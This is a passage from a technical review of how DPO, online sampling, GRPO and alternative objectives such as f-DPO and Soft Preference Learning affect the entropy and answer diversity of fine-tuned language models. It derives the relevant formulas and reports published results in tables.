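At $s=1$, the reference model is always identical to the model under training. Both log-ratios in the DPO loss are then zero, however far the model has moved from where it began, and each step follows

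$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right].$$

The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's correct answers is $\nabla\log\rho$, and over its wrong answers it is $\nabla\log(1-\rho)$. The average step for a prompt is therefore

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Fully online DPO in this form only raises the odds of a correct answer. Nothing in it keeps the model close to its starting distribution or preserves the variety of correct answers. For any one prompt, it pushes the model in the same direction as plain reward maximization, so the same drift from Milo to Luna applies. This also helps explain why online DPO and GRPO performed so similarly on math, since the GRPO runs used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

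The fall in entropy on math is therefore evidence that repeatedly training on fresh samples makes a model's outputs less diverse when there are almost no constraints. It is weaker evidence about DPO with a fixed target.

However, online DPO on math was more likely to become unstable when the reference model was kept fixed. The model's answers could shrink until they were far too short, while its reward on held-out problems fell. Early in training, its short answers were more often correct than its long ones, and in the unstable run it came to favor short answers to an extreme degree. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an entropy bonus to the loss on math at several strengths, but still found it difficult to keep entropy stable.

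The open-ended runs make a cleaner comparison because they all kept the starting model as their reference. Entropy fell less in these runs than in the math runs, even those with a fixed reference model. The target should be narrower on open-ended requests, because rewards rarely tie and β was ten times smaller. If the target were the main cause, we would therefore expect entropy to fall more on open-ended requests than on math.

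Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that gradual improvement and finer-grained rewards may have slowed the collapse. Their open-ended runs also capped gradient size at a tenth of the limit used on math, which could have slowed every kind of change. The models may still have been far from their targets when training stopped.

Some researchers counter likelihood displacement by adding a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from this term and noted that chosen responses had not become much less likely in the first place. With fresh samples, it is partly automatic that chosen responses stay likely, because the average log-probability of a model's own responses equals minus its entropy and so rises when entropy falls. Testing whether fresh sampling prevents displacement would require following the same set of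 responses throughout training.

### Responses the model would actually write

Offline pairs can come from the model itself or from elsewhere, and their source matters even when the pairs stay fixed throughout training. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds of fixed dataset for DPO on math problems. They call data "on-policy" if the model wrote it before training began, so all of their DPO runs were offline by the definition used here.

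They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters. For the model's own responses, they sampled eight answers to each problem and had GPT-4 choose the best and the worst. For outside responses, they used the dataset's official solution as the chosen response and an answer from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model, as the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

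| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Official solution | Model's own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Official solution | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Pairs written entirely by the model gave the best results at both model sizes, and the probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly when training on these pairs. With the 13B model, an outside rejected response did more harm than an outside chosen one, which fits the squeezing effect. The 33B model doesn't show this pattern, and its results vary much less.

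Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to an imbalance in the DPO gradient. As the probability of a rejected response approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response shrinks. But this imbalance is largely a result of taking derivatives with respect to probabilities, which training changes only indirectly, through the logits. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

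The softmax better explains why a model's own responses are safer to push down. The table shows how fast entropy changes when training slightly pushes down one of the four responses in the earlier example.

| Rejected response | Probability | Change in entropy per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | +0.17 |
| Second | 25% | −0.24 |
| Third | 10% | −0.28 |
| Fourth | 5% | −0.25 |

If the model writes the rejected response itself, it writes the first one 60% of the time, and the average effect on entropy is exactly zero. If the rejected response instead comes from a dataset that contains each of the four equally often, the average effect is −0.15. For any starting distribution, small pushes on responses drawn from the model have no average effect on entropy, while small pushes on responses chosen without regard to their probability reduce it, unless the distribution is uniform.

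This calculation leaves out the upward push on the chosen response and assumes that quality is unrelated to probability. It also depends on the samples being current, because training makes a fixed set of rejected responses rare, and pushing them down further starts to squeeze the distribution. Refreshing the samples keeps replacing them with responses that the model still writes. Yan and colleagues measured likelihood and quality but not diversity, so their results support the protective effect only indirectly.

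### What earlier comparisons found

Researchers first studied fresh sampling as a way to improve quality, not diversity. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the "negative gradient", meaning any training signal that makes a bad response less likely. PPO uses both, and supervised training on preferred answers uses neither. DPO normally uses only the negative gradient, while methods that repeatedly fine-tune a model on its own best answers use only fresh sampling.

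In simple choice problems and in tests with language models, both ingredients improved on offline training that only imitates good answers, and their benefits added up. The gain from fresh sampling is somewhat surprising, because the reward model that scores the samples learned from the same offline human preferences. Fresh sampling only applies those preferences to the current model's responses.

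Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. Training can then move probability towards those responses in stages, with each batch of samples a little closer to them than the last. If the model already writes good responses often, offline training may be enough.

They describe both ingredients as "mode-seeking" because they let a model quickly concentrate probability on some high-reward responses instead of raising the probability of all of them. They treat this as an advantage, and it is one for quality. But it could also reduce diversity, so a benchmark gain from fresh sampling doesn't show whether the model still gives varied answers.

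Yan and colleagues also cite an empirical study by Tang and colleagues (2024) of the gap between online and offline methods, which found that DPO generally works best when the model being trained wrote both responses in each pair. Lanchantin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They also found that DPO keeps most of the benefit when the samples are several steps old.

### Samples that are only slightly old

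Much of the recent evidence on entropy comes from reinforcement learning on math problems, where "off-policy" has a narrower meaning. The model writes a large batch of responses, and the training program splits the batch into parts and updates the model after each part. The first update uses samples from the current model, but by the second, the remaining samples are one update old. Researchers call these later updates off-policy, but the samples are far fresher than those in an offline DPO dataset, which may be thousands of updates old or come from another model.

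Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, compared one update per batch with two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and no KL penalty, sampling 16 responses to each problem. The model with one update per batch kept higher entropy and stayed closer to the starting model throughout training, even though only the other model had an entropy bonus.

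The model trained with one update per batch also varied the wording of its answers more than the model trained with two. Its Self-BLEU score, which is lower when answers differ more, was 62 against 74 on MATH-500 and about 63 against 70 on two sets of harder contest problems. The added variety did not always help it find a correct answer. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved slightly more of the 2024 contest problems than the two-update model (81% against 80%) but fewer of the 2025 ones (63% against 67%).

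Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied the number of updates further in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and reported its average next-token entropy, the share of problems it solved on one attempt, and the share it solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

| Updates per batch | Entropy | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
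|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Before training, the model's entropy on a sample of training prompts was about 0.37. Entropy still fell a lot when the model trained only on current samples, but additional updates made the drop much worse. The additional updates barely changed accuracy on one attempt, but the chance of finding a solution in many attempts fell.

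The age of the samples may be only part of the reason. Splitting a batch into four parts also means four times as many updates, each noisier because it uses fewer samples. The experiment changed sample age, update count and noise together, and all three could increase the loss of entropy.

Clipping probably also contributes to collapse. PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20% relative to the model that generated the sample. A token at 1% can reach only about 1.2% before this limit applies, while a token at 90% can never reach it. Clipping therefore holds back rare good tokens, but only after the model has changed since generating the sample, so it has no effect with one update per batch. When Jin and colleagues removed the limits, entropy ended at 0.067 instead of 0.018. When they raised only the upper limit, entropy increased during training,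 and it increased faster with more updates per batch. More updates thus speed up both rises and falls in entropy.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related cause in the software. Common training programs round log-probabilities to 16 bits, which on average makes the computed ratio of new to old probabilities slightly too large. Tokens whose probability is rising then reach the ratio's upper limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling reach its lower limit too late. Rounding may therefore cause some of the collapse in published experiments.

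### Why current samples can still narrow a model

Jin and colleagues traced most of the drop in entropy to tokens with positive advantages, meaning those in responses that score above average. A model samples likely tokens most often, so reinforcing successful responses mostly makes those tokens even more likely. Pushing down unsuccessful responses tends to raise entropy, because it mostly lowers the probability of likely tokens. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and rose to 0.88 when they trained only on those with advantages of zero or below.

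This is almost the reverse of the usual account of offline DPO, in which pushing down rejected responses causes the damage. The two findings are compatible because the rejected responses in an on-policy batch are mostly ones the model was already likely to produce. But Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also occurs under GRPO once a few tokens dominate, because an on-policy batch can still contain some unlikely tokens.

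Petrenko and colleagues give a condition for when strictly on-policy training narrows a model. If changing the probability of one token doesn't interfere with the others, the expected change in entropy after a small update is proportional to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\pi(a)\,A(a)\left(\log\pi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\log\pi(a')]\right)\right],$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of token $a$. Entropy falls when the likelier tokens also tend to be the better ones. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, and only one of them is correct. If the likelier answer is correct, on-policy training lowers entropy from the start. If the rarer answer is correct, entropy rises at the same initial rate, and starts to fall only after that answer has become the likelier one.

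Fresh sampling can be useful or harmful, depending on how often the starting model already writes the best responses. Tajwar and colleagues found it most useful when the model rarely writes them. In that case, it makes the model's answers more varied at first. Once good responses are common, further training mostly concentrates the model's answers on them. A fine-tuned assistant that already writes good answers starts near this later stage.

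### Amplifier or protection?

Collapse can happen without on-policy sampling, since the Olmo 3 Instruct model lost more than a third of its remaining semantic diversity during offline DPO. On-policy sampling also doesn't always cause severe collapse. Reinforcement learning from the Olmo 3 base model left most of the diversity intact, although many of the resulting models had learned little.

Training on fresh samples seems to amplify collapse when the model already favors good responses and is only weakly constrained to stay near its starting distribution. Most of the reinforcement learning runs with falling entropy meet both conditions, as does online DPO on math with a reference model that is updated at every step. Taking several updates from each batch worsens the diversity loss, at least with standard clipping.

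Fresh sampling is more likely to protect diversity when the alternative is a fixed dataset full of responses the model would rarely write. The evidence for this is less direct. The softmax calculation predicts it, and Yan and colleagues' results on quality and likelihood are consistent with it, but neither shows that training on fresh pairs makes a model's answers more varied.

A small addition to Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended experiment could settle much of this. The experiment's DPO runs share a starting model, a reference model, a loss and a β, and differ only in the age of their samples. Sampling many answers to the same new prompts from each trained model, including the offline one, would show how their semantic diversity differs. The comparison should use checkpoints with equal reward, because the online models improved far more than the offline one.

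## Does changing the target restore diversity?

If a narrow target causes collapse, a broader one should leave a model with more varied answers, and in most experiments it does. But changing the target also changes the gradients, and a model that stops training closer to its starting point keeps more diversity whatever its target.

### Replacing the divergence

One way to change the target is to measure distance from the reference model differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, did this for DPO and called the result f-DPO. An f-divergence takes the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, applies a convex function $f$, and averages over the reference model's responses:

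$$D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[f(\rho(y))\right].$$

Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the usual reverse KL, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives forward KL. The derivation of DPO then goes through with the derivative $f'$ in place of the logarithm, so the loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho(y_w))-\beta f'(\rho(y_l))\big)\right].$$

The unknown constant still cancels if $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero. The second condition ensures that the optimum never reduces a response's probability to zero. Both conditions hold for the two KL divergences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, and a family with a parameter $a$ that runs from reverse KL at 0 to forward KL at 1.

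For two responses with equal reference probabilities, an 80:20 vote and β = 0.1, the targets are:

| Divergence | Implicit reward, up to a constant | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | $\beta\log\rho$ | 99.9999:0.0001 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\beta\log\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$ | 99.99997:0.00003 |
| $a=0.5$ | $2\beta(1-\rho^{-1/2})$ | 99.1:0.9 |
| Forward KL | $-\beta/\rho$ | 96.5:3.5 |

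Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with each divergence and sampled 25 responses to every test prompt. A lower Self-BLEU score means the responses share less wording. The last column gives the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
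| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| $a=0.3$ | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| $a=0.5$ | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| $a=0.7$ | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The differences in diversity broadly fit the targets. Jensen-Shannon behaves almost like reverse KL for rare responses, and the models trained with these two divergences are nearly equally diverse. Forward KL has the broadest target, and the model trained with it gave the most varied responses.

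The forward-KL model also had the lowest accuracy. Accuracy here seems to mean how often the model ranks the preferred response first. If so, guessing would score 50%, and the model had learned little about the preferences. It may simply have kept the diversity it had before training. The comparison does not include the starting model, so it cannot show how much diversity each method lost.

The gradients support this suspicion. Reverse and forward KL give the same first update, but their updates soon differ. Suppose the chosen response keeps its probability while the rejected one's falls to a hundredth of its original value. At β = 0.1, the gradient on the rejected response keeps 77% of its initial strength under DPO's reverse KL, but only 1% under forward KL, so training on that pair has almost stopped.

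Forward KL doesn't protect the chosen response from displacement, either. If the chosen response has fallen to half its original probability and the rejected one to a tenth, halving both probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Under forward KL, the same change doubles the margin and lowers the loss.

### One objective, different end points

Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with PPO on writing positive film reviews, using GPT-2 large and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. PPO had access to that reward and ran with four penalty strengths, while f-DPO used β = 0.1. The f-DPO models got higher rewards for a given divergence from the reference model, as DPO had in a similar test by Rafailov and colleagues. At least one method had therefore again failed to reach its optimum.

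Even with nominally the same penalty, PPO's results depended on where the penalty was applied. For every divergence except reverse KL, adding it to the loss as a separate term worked better than subtracting it from the reward. Wang and colleagues explain that the other penalties vary more, which makes it harder to train the part of PPO that predicts future reward.

The printed formula suggests another cause. In the first version, it averages $f(\rho)$ over the trained model's responses instead of the reference model's. For forward KL, that average is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so subtracting it would reward the model for drifting away from the reference. If the code follows the formula, the two versions had different targets. PPO also fell behind under reverse KL, where the comparison is safer because PPO's usual penalty matches DPO's objective.

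### Weighting entropy separately

In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give separate weights to the KL penalty's entropy bonus and its preference for responses that the reference model finds likely:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

Setting α = β recovers the usual objective. To find the optimum, collect the terms as before:

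$$J(\pi)=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}}\right].$$

The best policy is proportional to the denominator, which is a power of the DPO optimum:

$$\pi_{\text{SPL}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}=\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\propto\left(\pi_{\text{DPO}}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

Solving for the reward and substituting into Bradley-Terry gives a loss for fixed pairs:

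$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses, whereas ordinary sampling temperature flattens the distribution of each token separately. At α/β = 2, the new target takes the square root of every probability in DPO's target and rescales. If Luna and Biscuit are equally good cat names and the reference model favors Luna 4 to 1, the new target favors Luna only 2 to 1. Changing β in ordinary DPO would leave the ratio at 4 to 1. At β = 0.1 and the same α/β, an 80:20 vote gives odds of about a thousand to one, instead of a million to one under DPO. At α = 1, the target would match the vote shares if the reference probabilities were equal.

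Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and values of α/β from 1 to 11. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept repeating the same names and relationships. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled them with strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 gave similar variety with much less damage to the text.

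For general chat, Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method tested, including methods that discard unlikely tokens.

For math, they trained a different Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and gave it 128 attempts at each problem. These are the results on the hard problems:

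| Method | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.43% | 48.8% | 0.86% | 28.0% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.24% | 54.1% | 0.85% | 30.6% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 1.24% | 58.3% | 0.78% | 29.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.2 | 0.91% | 43.1% | 0.85% | 31.9% |

More variety helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts, partly because it repeated fewer answers. But the best setting differed between the datasets, and α/β = 1.2 did worse than DPO on GSM8K. DPO also did better on medium-difficulty problems. When the researchers discarded unlikely tokens during sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems. Only some of the 200 problems sampled from each dataset were hard, so small differences may be due to chance.

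Calibration improved more consistently. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. On two multiple-choice tests, compared with the starting model, DPO increased overconfidence, while Soft Preference Learning improved calibration at similar accuracy. However, these results cover only the probabilities of four answer letters, which an ordinary token temperature can also correct.

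In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derived the same form of target for agents that fix software over many steps, using a ratio equivalent to α/β = 1.1. With the DPO version, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 49.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 57.7% when a selector picked one of 16 attempts. Its lead over a DPO method without the entropy bonus grew with the number of attempts, as one would expect if its attempts were more varied.

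### Changing which responses win

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and change how the preference pairs are selected. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. The chosen response is the most unusual one in a group near the top of the reward range, and the rejected response is the most typical one in a group near the bottom. With a threshold of 10%, each group covers a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward.

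The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a single prompt for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. Each score is the number of distinct values as a share of all valid answers, averaged over the three attributes.

| Training | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Diverse pairs, chosen by word frequency | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Diverse pairs, chosen by model probability | 45.7% | 46.3% |

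The starting model scored 24.1%, but that figure is not comparable with the other scores because fewer than half of its 10,000 answers were valid, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. It produced about 1,390 distinct first names, compared with 2,280 after offline DPO and 1,160 after online DPO, so only online DPO clearly reduced variety.

This fits the on-policy explanation, but the two DPO runs differed in length. The researchers selected the offline model after 50 steps and the online model after 400, so the online model had eight times as many updates, all on the same prompt, that could have narrowed its outputs.

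In this task, every valid answer has the same reward, so choosing the rarer of two valid answers adds a preference that the original reward did not contain. This preference can overshoot in a fixed dataset where the rarer answer always wins, because the DPO loss keeps falling as probability moves to the rarest answer. Diversity then depends on stopping training early enough, and the selected offline checkpoints came after only 50 or 100 steps. Online training can correct the overshoot because an answer that becomes common starts to lose.

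In a second task, the models had to give five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The reward model's scores varied on this task, and the researchers trained every model offline for 1,000 steps.

| Training | Distinct words in 16 answers | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| Diverse pairs, 10% threshold | 34.3 | 84% |
| Diverse pairs, 30% threshold | 54.3 | 68% |
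| Diverse pairs, 50% threshold | 72.1 | 40% |

At the same win rate as DPO, the method produced only about 10% more distinct words. With a 30% threshold, it produced 75% more. The model's output was then both more varied and higher in quality than at its starting point, but a good part of DPO's gain in quality was lost.

### Rewarding rare answers during on-policy training

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward in on-policy training. Among the responses in a batch that score above a threshold, they pick the one that the reference model finds most likely and call it the anchor, $z$. Every response above the threshold then receives

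$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right].$$

Inserting this into the formula for the target gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

which is the same for every good response. In the cat example, Biscuit receives exactly the extra reward it needs to match Luna.

Ordinary training usually collapsed when the task was to pick 1 or 2 at random. With the changed reward, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. Both numbers had equal rewards, so this does not show that the original target caused the collapse. The bonus in the changed reward also reinforces the rarer number more strongly whenever it appears, which directly counteracts the drift of on-policy training.

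They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests. The new method reached almost the same training reward as RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE (15.4 against 15.6). It increased phrase diversity from 0.514 to 0.543 and the number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.9 to 4.1. Semantic diversity did not recover. It was 0.220 before training, 0.192 after RLOO and 0.186 after the new method. A version with a forward KL penalty produced 4.6 kinds of answer, but its semantic diversity was only 0.193.

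The result was similar in drug design. On one task, the changed reward raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, while a broader measure of structural variety went from 67 to 59, a difference within the variation between runs. Even when all individual responses are equally likely, a kind of response with many slightly different versions is more likely to appear than a kind with few.

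Other changes to on-policy objectives carry their own risks. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, which in their theory prevents collapse without a KL penalty. But according to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, weakening or replacing the KL penalty often destabilizes training even when it widens the range of solutions.

### Did the target matter, or did the model move less?

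In Soft Preference Learning, α changes both the target and the point at which the loss stops pushing. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the necessary changes in their log-ratio are:

| α | To reach the ideal optimum for an 80:20 vote | To lower the loss on a fixed winner to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 13.9 nats | 22.5 nats |
| 0.2 | 6.9 nats | 11.3 nats |
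| 1.1 | 1.3 nats | 2.0 nats |

Both columns shrink in the same proportion. A model trained with a larger α may therefore stay diverse because its target is broader, or because its training signal faded before training had changed the model much. Yu and colleagues saw the second effect in a related loss based on KTO, where performance dropped when they made the entropy weight too large. They attribute the drop to vanishing gradients.

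The most informative baseline for α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 would be ordinary DPO with β = 0.2. Both treat the votes identically and, when the reference probabilities are equal, converge to the same point. They differ only in how strongly they weight the reference model. Slocum and colleagues used β = 0.1 in every run, so they did not make this comparison.

The reference model also changes the gradients from the first step. In DPO every margin m starts at zero, but in Soft Preference Learning it starts at (α − β) times the log-ratio of the two responses under the reference model. Yang and colleagues found that such log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47 nats in one dataset. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, if the reference model favors the chosen response by 47 nats, the margin starts at 4.7 and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the gradient is 0.009 instead of 0.5. If it favors the rejected response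 by the same amount, the factor is 0.99. Early training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly.

There is also reason to doubt that these models reach their new optimum. Suppose the DPO optimum gives one good response 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over a million bad ones. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves the good response with only 0.3%. It is still more likely than any single bad response, but the bad ones together get 99.7%. Language allows far more than a million bad responses, so an exact optimum at a high temperature could be mostly nonsense. Slocum and colleagues' models did not produce mostly nonsense even at α/β = 11, which suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum.

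Comparing models at equal reward removes part of the problem, since a model that has barely moved from its starting point usually gets a lower reward. Lanchantin and colleagues made the strongest comparison of this kind, because they varied β in ordinary DPO and so included models that had probably moved different distances. On the five-word story task, training on diverse pairs produced at least as many distinct words as DPO at any given reward. Slocum and colleagues also compared diversity at equal reward, but they varied only how they sampled from a single DPO model. An earlier checkpoint of that model might have had the same reward and more diversity.

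None of these experiments compares diversity at equal KL divergence. Wang and colleagues matched divergence but compared reward. One of Slocum and colleagues' quality measures is cross-entropy with the reference model, which equals the KL divergence plus the model's own entropy. So if two models have equal cross-entropy, the one with more entropy has a smaller KL divergence from the reference. None of the experiments on language models established that training had converged. Gradient gating, which changes the updates but keeps the objective's purpose, could have been a useful contrast, but its tests did not measure diversity.

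A model that merely changes less during training should not end up more diverse than it began, unless ordinary training would also have increased its diversity. Pan and colleagues' independent test of Soft Preference Learning allows this check. They trained four models offline on UltraFeedback and included a baseline labeled RLHF, apparently trained with the DPO loss. The table shows semantic diversity, with quality scores out of 10 in parentheses.

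| Model | Before training | Baseline | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.2 (6.00) | 28.7 (6.30) | 30.1 (6.29) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.5 (5.32) | 29.1 (5.68) | 30.8 (5.15) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 (7.78) | 27.4 (7.90) | 30.3 (7.82) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 (7.67) | 27.7 (7.80) | 27.4 (6.71) |

The two Qwen models became more diverse than they were before training, at almost the same quality as the baseline. Moving less from the starting model cannot easily explain that. The smaller Llama model also gained diversity but lost quality, and the larger one lost both. Pan and colleagues blame the separate weights, which they think make training sensitive to the starting model.

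Their own method makes it even harder to infer the target from the results. It drops the reference model and gives the log-probabilities a weight of 0.004, while the baseline uses β = 0.01. If raters split 80:20 between two answers that the reference model considers equally likely, the method's target favors the preferred answer by about $10^{150}$ to 1, compared with $10^{60}$ to 1 for the baseline. Yet the method produced more semantic diversity than the baseline on all four models. Dropping the reference model could broaden the choice among equally good answers, but both targets would leave almost no diversity wherever raters clearly prefer one answer. All four models kept at least 96% of their original semantic diversity under this method, so training probably stopped far from the target.
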